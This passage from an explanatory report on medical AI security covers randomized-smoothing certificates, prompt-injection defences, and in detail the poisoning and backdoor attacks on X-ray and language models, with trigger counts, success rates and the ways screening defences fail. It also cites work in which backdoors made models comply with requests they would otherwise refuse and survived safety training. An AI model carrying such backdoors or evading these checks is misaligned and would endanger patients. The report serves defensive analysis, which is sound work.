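σ is the standard deviation of the noise. p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, and p₂ a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. To measure the size of an alteration, one squares the change in every pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. No alteration smaller than r can change the outcome of the vote, whatever method the attacker uses.

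If the triage device used noise with σ = 0.5 and gave the same answer for 99% of the noisy copies of a film, r would be about 1.16. The guarantee would then cover a change of one grey level in all 50,176 pixels, which has size 0.88. It would not cover a change of two grey levels in every pixel (size 1.76) or turning two black pixels white (size 1.41).

Even this modest guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, which would hide a thin rim of air around a lung. With σ = 0.05, more of the film would remain readable, but r would shrink to the equivalent of about an eighth of a grey level per pixel. Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, identify the same conflict for large images in general.

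More votes help only a little. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), each certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies and has a 0.1% risk of error. With σ = 0.5, the triage device would have an r of only about 1.6 even if all 10,000 votes agreed. If each run took a hundredth of a second, one film would take 100 seconds unless the hospital paid for computers to run the copies in parallel. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this computing time the method's main weakness.

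The word "certified" can also mislead a clinician. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate doesn't show that the answer is right or that the film is genuine. If an attacker has already altered a film enough to hide a pneumothorax, the vote may strongly favour "normal", and the software will then certify that wrong answer. Rotating or shifting a film changes many pixel values by a large amount, so the certificate is unlikely to cover those changes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack whose changes exceed the certified limit but are invisible to people, and which still obtains a certificate for the wrong answer.

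The guarantee also applies only to the label. An attack could leave a film's label as "pneumothorax" but lower its score from 95% to 55%, which matters if the hospital sorts its queue by score. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to limit such changes. It groups predictions by confidence and calculates how far each group's stated confidence could drift from its actual accuracy under attack. On eight medical datasets, with transformer models, the calculated limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups.

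However, the limits were loose, typically 30 to 50 percentage points away from the error they were meant to bound. They held much less often on three datasets whose test images differed from those used to set the limits. The method also uses the slope at a single point to estimate how fast confidence changes, so it is an approximation, not a strict proof. It covered alterations only up to size 0.1, which is about a ninth of a grey level per pixel on the triage device's films.

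### Limiting what a language model can do

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) extends smoothing to a medical model that answers questions about images. It adds noise only to the image, so its certificate can't cover a sentence planted in the text. An instruction written across a scan would usually also be far too large a change for the certificate to cover. Language models therefore need other protections against planted instructions.

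One defence is to separate data from instructions. The hospital's software puts the task in one field and the discharge note or guideline in another, which is marked as reference material and not instructions. This helps only as far as the model has learned to use the marking, because it processes both fields as one sequence of text. A stricter design limits the consequences by preventing a model that reads outside documents from placing orders or changing the record.

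The clinical studies described earlier mostly tested simpler measures. Telling models that some details might be wrong cut their failures on invented details by about a third. Rewording the question helped some models much more than others, and using a second model as a filter made little difference.

Restricting a model's outputs limits the damage when these measures fail. A medical coding assistant that can return only codes from an approved list cannot recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman, though it can still choose the wrong code. Ordinary software can check free-text advice. A drug-interaction checker should block a suggestion to combine ibuprofen with warfarin, whether it came from an attack, bad training data or a mistake. The checker must get the list of the patient's other drugs from the record, because a manipulated model may leave some out.

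Clinician confirmation is useful if the clinician can compare the output with something the model didn't write. For example, a doctor who opens the liver scan may see a tumour that the model's report rules out. But if the doctor reads only a fluent summary of a tampered guideline, there is nothing to compare it with, and a deleted warning would be especially hard to notice. The attack studies tested the models alone, so they don't show how often a doctor would have caught the bad advice.

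### Protecting the file

Digital signatures avoid the contest between detector and attacker. The X-ray machine computes a short fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key. The triage device computes the fingerprint again and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed even one pixel by one grey level, the check fails. The check works equally well against invisible noise and a painted-out tumour, doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and doesn't depend on keeping the method secret. The device can sign its result file in the same way, so that nobody can change the answer undetected on its way back to the archive.

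A signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since signing. An adversarial patch on a camera lens, a disturbance fed into an ECG sensor and a wrong name typed at the machine all affect the data before signing, so the resulting files would still receive valid signatures. Legitimate compression or resizing breaks the signature, so the hospital has to sign the new version, and every system that holds a signing key becomes another target for attackers. Images on a disc from another clinic may have no signature that the hospital can verify. The hospital can still use them, but the software should mark them as unverified.

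Encrypted transfer stops someone on the network from reading or altering a film on its way to the archive or a cloud server. Films already in storage need access control, which limits who can change them and records who did. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska note that many picture archives lack modern security features, so adding them may be the most useful place to start. Limiting who can submit films and see exact scores also deprives a black-box attacker of feedback. Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to certificates as well, because certificates can help an attacker find the changes that work. Access control also protects training data, although it can't screen out data poisoned before it arrived.

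### What a second reader can catch

Zhou's mammogram study showed that radiologists are poor at spotting tampering, so asking one to check whether each film looks genuine would waste time and give false reassurance.

An invisible change to the film leaves the collapsed lung in view, so a radiologist who reads the film before looking at the software's answer can diagnose the collapse as usual, even without noticing the change. This defence fails if the attacker has edited the disease out of the image. The radiologist then needs an earlier image, a different test or symptoms that don't fit what the image shows.

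People are good at noticing implausible outputs, such as a pneumothorax score for a knee or a normal report beside an obvious tumour. But most films show no pneumothorax, so a missing flag is nearly always correct and rarely looks implausible. A second reader is therefore much more likely to catch a false alarm than a hidden pneumothorax.

If the triage device fails to flag a film showing a collapsed lung, the radiologist will eventually read the film and see the collapse, but by then the patient may have waited behind forty others. The hospital can set a maximum waiting time for every film, flagged or not, and have someone read a random sample of unflagged films early. The time limit protects the patient even if nobody works out why the flag was missing.

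## What happens when training data are corrupted on purpose?

Someone who can alter a model's training data can make the model misjudge one kind of patient, or fail only on inputs that contain a secret mark. In laboratory studies, a few dozen corrupted X-rays or a few hundred corrupted documents were enough, and ordinary test scores often barely changed. Manufacturers can control who has access to the data and screen them for tampering, but every check they have misses at least one kind.

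### Flipped labels, false content and backdoors

The simplest method is to flip labels. Suppose 40 of the 713 pneumothorax films in the triage device's training set show only a thin rim of air, and an insider relabels 24 of them "no findings". Training pushes the model's score for a group of similar films towards the share of them labelled positive. For thin rims, that share drops from 100% to 40%, so a device with a threshold of 50% would stop flagging them. If the insider had picked 24 of the 713 films at random, each kind of pneumothorax would have lost about 3% of its positive labels, and the device would hardly have changed.

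A test could reveal this, unless the insider had also altered the test labels. If thin rims were equally common among 201 test films with a pneumothorax, the device would miss about 11 of them.

Language models learn from running text, so an attacker can corrupt them by planting false content in that text. The model learns to predict the next word, and each article claiming that a drug is safe in pregnancy makes it slightly more likely to write the same. Fifty false articles would probably have little effect among 50,000 accurate ones about that drug, but they could have a large effect among 200.

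A backdoor attack trains a model to respond to a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to some films that show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and labels them "no findings". In a simple linear model, every film starts at a score of −2, a collapsed lung adds 4, and training on the poisoned films makes the mark subtract 4. An unmarked film with a collapsed lung scores 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of pneumothorax. With the mark, the same film scores −2, or 12%.

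The model subtracts nothing when a film lacks the mark, so the scores on the manufacturer's unmarked test films stay exactly the same. In a deep network, however, the same parameters process both the mark and the anatomy, so scores on unmarked films may shift slightly.

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines a backdoor's attack success rate as the share of inputs with the trigger that activate the backdoor. An attacker wants both this rate and the model's accuracy on clean inputs to be high.

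### Medical misinformation in a training set

The best-known medical study of false content in training data is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). The researchers simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They first sorted its parts by how easily an outsider could have added something. Most of The Pile's medical terms came from PubMed papers and abstracts, which they considered stable, but a significant share came from web pages, which anyone can publish.

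The team used GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. The articles averaged 600 tokens (words or fragments of words). The team then trained language models from scratch, replacing some of the genuine text with these articles. One group of models had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from the false articles. Other experiments used smaller shares.

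The most cited result comes from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 104.7 billion tokens, of which 0.001% were false. That is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,750 articles of average length. Most of the training text had nothing to do with medicine, so the false share of the text on the poisoned topics would have been much higher than 0.001%.

The team measured the harm by giving the models plain openings, such as a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewing hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The 0.001% share was the smallest that significantly increased harmful output. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the increase as 4.8% but doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative change. If a clean model wrote harmful passages 20% of the time, the poisoned model's rate would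 be 24.8% on the first reading and about 21% on the second. Percentage points seem more likely, because a one-point difference would be hard to distinguish from chance in a few hundred passages.

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on standard benchmarks, including medical exam questions, which supports the warning that exam scores can't rule out poisoning. But models this small probably do little better than guessing on medical exams, so equal scores are weaker evidence than they would be for a capable model.

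Alber and colleagues also tried three common remedies. They told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. But these models were trained only to continue text, so the remedies might work better on a chatbot trained to follow instructions.

The team's own defence checks what the model writes. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple claims, such as "this drug may treat that disease", and a program looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships between 21,706 medical concepts. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* makes clear what the published percentages measure:

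| Measure, per passage | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 91.9% | Share of harmful passages that the filter flagged |
| Precision | 80.3% | Share of flagged passages that were harmful |
| F1 | 85.7% | Harmonic mean of recall and precision |
| Accuracy | 78.1% | Share of all passages that the filter judged correctly |

For single claims, the F1 score was lower, at 80.5%. (Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3% and call the prompts adversarial, though they were plain.)

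The F1 score makes the filter look more practical than it is. The four figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the filter also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only one passage in ten were harmful, about 85% of the filter's alarms would be false. A hospital could use the filter to select passages for review, but staff would soon tire of it if every alarm interrupted them.

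### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger model, which is trained on more text, does not take proportionally more poisoned documents to corrupt. The study was by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

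The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The team judged success by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

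The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse, and it worked about equally well with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000.

For a medical developer, this means a huge dataset offers little protection against a backdoor, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model prescribe the wrong drug. Gibberish is easy to learn, and a doctor would notice it immediately. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found complex backdoors harder to create. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a medical assistant. Continued training on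 clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

False content probably follows a different rule. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents, whereas a false claim about a vaccine is contradicted by every accurate page on the subject. This would explain why Yang and colleagues, whose harmful fine-tuning used no trigger, saw some kinds of bad advice increase until about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Developers should therefore still consider what share of the text on each topic is false, especially for rarely mentioned drugs.

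Getting poisoned text into the training set may be the hardest part of the attack, and Anthropic considers this the attacker's main limitation. Prompt injection is an easier way to attack a hospital chatbot that looks up documents, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes it as often more pressing than data poisoning.

### Backdoors in X-rays and patient records

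Image models can need even fewer poisoned examples. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) added a small white square to some of 4,708 chest X-rays and changed the labels of those images from "pneumonia" to "normal". The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Share of training films poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
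|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% (about 47 films) | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% (about 235 films) | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% (about 471 films) | 100% | 75.6% |

With 47 poisoned films in the training data, the model classified nearly every pneumonia film with the square as normal. Its accuracy on clean films was slightly higher than without poisoning, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem. At 10% poisoning, accuracy fell on average but varied widely between runs, so an attacker who poisoned that many films would risk discovery.

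The X-rays were 28 by 28 pixels, so even a tiny square covered about 1% of the image. An attack on full-size X-rays might need a different number of poisoned examples.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model, whatever the size of its dataset. Tamang's result casts doubt on using that as a rule of thumb, and much of the review's evidence comes from general benchmarks. For example, its table lists clinical documentation and diagnosis as the application for language models, but standard language datasets as the test conditions. Manufacturers shouldn't assume that fewer than 100 poisoned samples are harmless.

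Models that show the reasons for their answers can have backdoors too. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes attacks on PIP-Net, which explains its decisions by pointing to typical image parts. The attackers fine-tuned versions for skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a trigger changed about 85% of the answers. The attacks lowered accuracy by up to five percentage points, a drop that a manufacturer might notice if it had a clean version for comparison.

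*SoK* (2024), a review of security and privacy in healthcare AI, cites work reporting that backdoors can also affect models that use patient records. The trigger could be an unusual combination of ordinary values, each of which would pass a range check. But the success rates for images don't apply to records, because a record has far fewer places to hide a trigger than an image does.

### Poisoning by one hospital

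In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends its parameter changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends back an updated model. If someone has poisoned one hospital's data, the updated model carries the effects to the other hospitals, which can't inspect the poisoned records. A malicious hospital can also directly alter the parameter changes it sends.

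Abtahi and colleagues report a simulation in which a single malicious participant poisoned the fine-tuning of a shared language model. Each participant had 10,000 examples, and 250 poisoned ones gave an attack success rate of at least 60%. Those 250 examples are 2.5% of one hospital's data, and would be 0.05% of the total in a consortium of 50 equally large hospitals. Based on expert judgement rather than measurement, they estimate that a similar attack on a real consortium might go unnoticed for more than a year.

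The server can limit the influence of extreme updates, for example by taking the median of the updates instead of the average. Suppose nine honest hospitals submit updates that would each raise a parameter by 0.1, while a tenth submits one that would lower it by 5. The average would lower the parameter by 0.41, whereas the median would raise it by 0.1, the same result as if the tenth hospital had not taken part.

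A careful attacker can avoid this defence by keeping each change within the normal range. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers did so. Stricter limits could also exclude an honest children's hospital, whose updates may look unusual because its patients differ from those at other hospitals. If privacy rules prevent the server from examining individual updates, it can't easily trace a bad one to its sender.

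### Checking the sources and the people

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends that developers document their source systems, the periods covered and any filtering, and that hospital security staff verify these records before the hospital uses a model. If a problem appears later, the manufacturer can find and remove the suspect batch. But a poisoned image can still have an accurate provenance record. Abtahi and colleagues point out that radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts can often add or change data as part of their normal jobs.

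Provenance checks have to cover finished models too. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts without harming its performance on other tasks. The researchers tested this on 1,025 false facts without poisoning any training data. A digital signature on the model file wouldn't reveal changes made before the supplier signed it.

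A manufacturer can check its labellers by having someone else re-read a random sample of films. Suppose the "no findings" class contains 7,448 films, including 36 pneumothorax films that an insider deliberately mislabelled. A second reader who checks 500 films chosen at random from this class has about a 92% chance of finding at least one flipped label. On average, however, the reader would find only two or three, which would look like honest mistakes. Recording who made each label would help, because an insider's errors might cluster on one kind of film.

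Re-reading images to check their labels won't reveal a clean-label attack, because the poisoned images keep their true labels and are altered only by a faint pattern. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images in a standard collection of everyday photographs. The resulting backdoor worked 95.7% of the time, although the pattern changed pixels by at most 10 grey levels.

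### Screening for hidden groups

Anomaly screening uses the trained model to look for poisoned examples. For each training film, the manufacturer records the model's activations, the internal values it computes on the way to an answer. When films are grouped by their activations, those that the model classifies by a planted mark tend to fall into a separate group from those it classifies by anatomy.

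Tamang tested two ways of finding that group. Clustering always divides each class in two, so it flags the smaller part only if that part makes up at most 35% of the class. Without this limit, it would flag part of every class. Spectral ranking scores films by their distance from the class average along the direction in which the class varies most.

On the chest X-rays, clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and flagged none when the data were clean. When 10% of the everyday photographs were poisoned, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Spectral ranking did barely better than chance.

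The 35% limit explains why clustering failed. The photographs belonged to ten classes, each with 10% of the images. Poisoning another 10% and moving them all into one class left half of that class poisoned. This probably explains why spectral ranking failed too, because the average of a half-poisoned class lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, and images in both are about equally far from it.

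Small classes are therefore a weak point. If an attacker moved 400 poisoned films into the triage device's large "no findings" class, they would make up about 5% of it, well under the limit. The same number added to the 713 pneumothorax films would make up 36%, and clustering would not flag them. A backdoor in the pneumothorax class would cause false alarms instead of missed cases, but enough false alarms could push real emergencies down the queue.

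Screening also requires the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished device usually won't have. Tamang's visible square with false labels is easy to detect, but Yang, Huang and colleagues report that their faint pattern still worked against current backdoor defences.

### Checks before each update

A manufacturer should keep a clean test set that neither the labellers nor the people training the model can change. Testing the model on this set can reveal flipped labels and general damage. To look for a backdoor, testers can add common marks, such as stickers and side markers, to copies of the films and see whether the model's answers change, but they can't try every possible trigger.

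Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, as Souly's team saw, but a manufacturer can't rely on this. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites Anthropic research in which backdoors survived three standard kinds of safety training.

Each update gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the training data, so the manufacturer should run the old and new versions on the same films before releasing the new one. Someone should look at every film on which the answer changed, because matching total scores don't rule out a problem. Both versions might flag 190 of 201 collapsed lungs, while the new one misses a group of patients that the old one handled correctly.

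Comparing the old and new versions also helps when performance falls after release. Abtahi and colleagues warn that poisoning can resemble known inequalities in care or dataset shift (drift), in which a model gets worse because the patients or machines have changed. Staff may therefore not suspect an attack. If both versions do worse on recent films than on earlier ones, the patients or equipment have probably changed. If only the new version does worse, the update is the more likely cause, and the manufacturer can return to the old version while it investigates.

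Abtahi and colleagues also propose comparing models from several suppliers and sending cases on which they disagree to a clinician. They haven't tested this or worked out its cost. It would fail if the suppliers had all built on the same poisoned model, because their products could make the same mistake.

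## How do honest labelling errors change what a clinical model learns?

Honest labelling errors do the most damage when they follow a pattern. A model with enough examples can average out errors that are spread evenly across the data, and some networks have lost almost no performance with one label in five wrong. But if the errors fall mainly on one kind of patient, the model learns them, and far fewer wrong labels can make it miss those patients.

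### Software that reads reports

Many large image collections get their labels from programs that search radiology reports. ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest films from one American centre, is a well-known example. Its labelling program looked for keywords and tried to recognise negations such as "no pneumothorax". In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 films from each class and accepted a label whenever the film could plausibly show the finding.

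| Label | Correct on his review | Correct according to the dataset's makers |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumothorax, films without a chest drain | 60% | – |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 100% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 93% |
| Normal | 76% | 87% |
| Emphysema | 14% | – |

The developers' figures measure how well the program read reports, and they come from a different collection. Oakden-Rayner thinks the reports themselves are the bigger problem. For example, even a perfect text-reading program could not extract the right labels from a follow-up report that says only "no change".

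The emphysema result has a simpler cause. The program had matched the word "emphysema", but in 86% of those films the patient had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, and not the lung disease.

A model can score well on the pneumothorax labels by recognising chest drains, the tubes that let the trapped air out. About 80% of the positive films showed a drain, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed, although the label was still technically right. A triage device trained on these labels could flag patients who already have treatment and miss those who need it. The 60% figure for films without a drain is uncertain. If drains were equally common in the sample of 50, the figure is based on about ten films, and the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 26% to 88%.

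One reader did the audit, using images with reduced brightness detail. He checked only films labelled with the finding, so he couldn't say how many collapsed lungs the program had missed.

Label errors in a collection like ChestX-ray14 probably aren't independent. Just 151 patients, with more than 50 films each, supply about 10% of its images. If successive reports on one of these patients contain only "no change", the same error can enter the training data dozens of times.

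Asking radiologists directly works better, but they may not all interpret the question the same way. For MURA, a public set of arm and hand X-rays, radiologists marked each study normal or abnormal as they reported it. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 studies and found that the radiologists had labelled 92% of fractures abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team that created the set told him that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

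### Experts, billing codes and stand-ins

Experts also disagree when they have identical information. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, using labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated how ill the patient was in the same 60 cases, using a five-point scale and six values such as heart rate and blood pressure. The team trained one model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from an outside intensive-care dataset.

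The models' predictions barely agreed. Their average kappa was 0.255, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was lower for patients about to leave intensive care alive than for those about to die.

A model trained on one consultant's labels can learn that consultant's idea of "very ill", as two of the consultants show. One put 3% of the Glasgow cases in the middle category and 10% in the most severe, while the other put 37% in the middle and 2% in the most severe. On the outside data, the first consultant's model put 1% of records in the middle category and 11% in the most severe, while the second consultant's model put 13% and 2% there.

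Sixty cases are very few for five categories, and the models reproduced even their own consultant's labels poorly, with F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.77. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from unstable models rather than the doctors. The consultants also didn't label the same cases twice, so we don't know how consistent each of them was.

Still, the problem isn't limited to Glasgow. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.34 among pathologists diagnosing breast lesions, and only 0.085 among clinical annotators deciding whether chest X-ray reports described pneumonia. So replacing the text-searching program with people who read the same reports may not help much.

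Majority voting, the usual way to resolve disagreement, did badly here. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254 on the outside data. The score rose to 0.438 when the vote included only consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well. This method selects consultants who apply simple, consistent rules, but their labels may still be wrong.

Both scores also depend on a stand-in for the true outcome. The consultants had rated severity, but the team counted the mildest rating as a prediction that the patient would leave alive within the hour, and the most severe as a prediction of death. A model that correctly rates a patient as stable is therefore marked wrong if the patient stays another night because no ward bed is free. If a manufacturer trained a model on discharge times, the model would partly learn when beds come free.

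Billing codes are another stand-in. A code usually covers a whole hospital stay, while a film shows one moment of it. If a manufacturer applies a stay's pneumothorax code to all six of its films, any taken before the lung collapsed or after it recovered are wrongly labelled positive. Coding habits differ between hospitals, so a manufacturer has to measure its own error rate by comparing a sample of codes with the films.

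### The noise transition matrix

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes errors like these with a noise transition matrix. For each true class, it gives the probability of each recorded label. For pneumothorax it has four entries:

| | Recorded as negative | Recorded as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 1 − b | b |
| Truly positive | a | 1 − a |

Here a is the share of real pneumothoraces recorded as negative, and b is the share of films without one recorded as positive. Now take all films with a certain appearance, and let p be the true probability that such a film shows a pneumothorax. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the probability that its label is positive:

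q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

A model with enough training films learns q, although the hospital wants p.

Suppose first that every label has a 0.2 chance of flipping. A film whose correct label is positive with probability p is then labelled positive with probability q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.2. Since q is above 50% exactly when p is, a device that flags films above 50% makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. Its scores become less extreme, so a film that would have scored 90% gets 74%, and one that would have scored 10% gets 26%.

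Suppose 30% of films that show a pneumothorax are labelled negative, and every film without one is labelled correctly. If the true probability of pneumothorax is p, the probability of a positive label is q = 0.7p, which reaches 0.5 only when p is about 0.71. The device therefore no longer flags patients whose true probability is between 50% and 71%.

The second case does more harm with far fewer errors. In a dataset like SmartChest's, with 713 pneumothorax films among 9,560, flipping each label with probability 0.2 would produce about 1,900 wrong labels. Mislabelling 30% of the pneumothorax films as negative would produce 214, or about 2% of the dataset.

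In both cases the scores still put the films in the right order, because q rises whenever p does. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites earlier work showing that training for the best AUC leads to the same model with corrupted labels as with clean ones. Label errors should therefore do less harm to a device that sorts the queue by score than to one that flags films at a fixed threshold.

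This holds only if errors are equally likely for every film in a class, which isn't the case when a program labels films by reading their reports. Suppose the program misses 60% of pneumothoraces on follow-up films, where the report says "no change", but only 5% on first films. A follow-up film with a true probability of 90% then gets a score of 36%, while a first film with a true probability of 50% gets about 48%, so the patient more likely to have a collapsed lung waits longer.

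Filling in the matrix also requires an audit that starts from real pneumothoraces and counts how many have negative labels, which gives the value of a. Oakden-Rayner instead started from positive labels and counted how many were right. The difference between the two measures is large for a rare finding. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 films have positive labels, and 90% of those labels are right. If 1% of the 95,000 negative labels hide a pneumothorax, the labels miss 950 cases and identify 4,500, so a is 17%. The threshold then moves from 50% to about 60%, even though 99% of the negative labels are correct.

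### Memorization

The formula assumes that a model learns the average label for films that look alike. Large networks can also memorize the labels of individual films. *L_DMI* (2019), a paper on training with wrong labels, cites experiments in which deep networks easily memorized completely random labels. Nothing in an image predicts a random label, so the networks must have learned each image's label separately.

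A network tends to learn wrong labels late in training. Early on, thousands of correctly labelled X-ray films push its parameters in the same direction, while scattered wrong labels push in different directions and largely cancel out. Once the network gets the ordinary films right, they add little to the loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from films whose labels don't fit the pattern, and further training fits those labels too. If a film of a collapsed lung was mislabelled as normal, the network then confidently calls it normal, and it may do the same with films that closely resemble it, such as the next day's film of the same patient.

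Stopping training early can limit how much a network memorises wrong labels, but only when the errors are scattered. A systematic error is a pattern, so the network learns it early, along with the anatomy. If a model matches every label that its manufacturer knows is wrong, it has overfitted.

### Four experiments that seem to conflict

The share of wrong labels that a medical model can tolerate has varied widely across recent experiments. Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, trained models on 10,604 tissue slides and put the limit at about 10%. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MPVT+*, saw performance decline when they trained on liver tumours with faulty outlines. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot annotation correction for lightweight retinal vessel image segmentation*, found little change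 until more than half the labels were wrong. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *LFE-UNet*, added speckle to liver outlines and saw almost no effect.

| Task and score | Type of error | Correct labels | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coeliac disease on slides (F1) | Random flips | 0.914 | 0.906 at 10%, 0.879 at 20%, 0.480 at 50% |
| Lung cancer type on slides (F1) | Random change of class | 0.763 | 0.757 at 10%, 0.759 at 20%, 0.643 at 50% |
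| Colon findings on slides (F1) | Random changes | 0.831 | 0.833 at 10%, 0.829 at 20%, 0.807 at 50% |
| Liver tumour outlines on CT (overlap) | Real drawing faults | 0.751 | 0.732 at 50%, 0.706 at 100% |
| Retinal vessels (sensitivity) | Vessels displaced in every label | 0.776 | 0.689 for the smallest shift, 0.426 for the largest |
| Liver outlines on CT (overlap) | Speckle | 0.954 | 0.953 at the highest intensity |

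The slide results are for a vision transformer, which performed best of the three designs with correct labels. The overlap score is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two areas.

The 10% limit comes from only one of the three slide tasks, coeliac disease, which was the only one where performance dropped significantly with 20% of labels wrong. Marini and colleagues suggest this happened because the task has two classes, so a flipped label reverses the answer, and because its dataset was the smallest, with 1,499 slides against 6,555 for colon. The tasks differed in both respects, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations, but arithmetic supports both.

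With two classes and half the labels flipped, q is 0.5 whatever p is, so the labels contain no information about the true class. The score of 0.480 is about what one would expect. With four lung classes, half the labels can be wrong and the true class is still the most common label, at 50% against about 17% for each of the other three.

A larger training set helps because correct labels on similar examples can outnumber the wrong ones. If each label has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the chance that most of the labels on nine similar slides are wrong is about 2%. If each has a two-in-five chance, that figure rises to 27%, and it takes about a hundred similar slides to bring it back to 2%.

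The coeliac set also had few positives. Flipping 20% of its labels leaves about 227 of the 284 coeliac slides correctly labelled and mislabels about 243 normal slides as coeliac, so more than half of the "coeliac" labels would be wrong. The F1 score fell only to 0.879, which is rather impressive.

The team then repeated the training with labels from SKET, a program that extracts findings from pathology reports. They estimated its error rate at 2% to 5%, found no significant loss of performance, and concluded that the amount of error matters more than its nature. Their counts give reason to doubt this conclusion. At one of the two hospitals, doctors had labelled 61 slides as coeliac disease and SKET only 47, so SKET missed at least 14 (23%). The test set had ten coeliac slides from that hospital, too few to show whether the model had learned to miss such patients.

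In the liver-tumour study, a 100% error rate means that every scan had a faulty outline, not that every pixel was wrong. An outline that spills into neighbouring tissue or stops short still covers much of the tumour, which would explain why the score fell by less than five points. These mistakes were real, so they are more informative than simulated ones. But the scans that people outlined badly may also have been harder, and the smaller drop at 50% could be chance (p = 0.068).

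A small labelling error can move a label entirely off a thin structure such as a retinal vessel. If a vessel is three pixels wide and its label shifts by three pixels, the two no longer overlap, whereas the same shift on a liver 150 pixels wide leaves 98% of the width covered. Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 retinal photographs cut into small patches. When fewer than half the patches had displaced labels, most labels on vessel pixels were still correct and q stayed above one half. Beyond that point, the network increasingly classified vessels as background, and its sensitivity collapsed. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 92.0% at the largest shift, because most of a retina is background.

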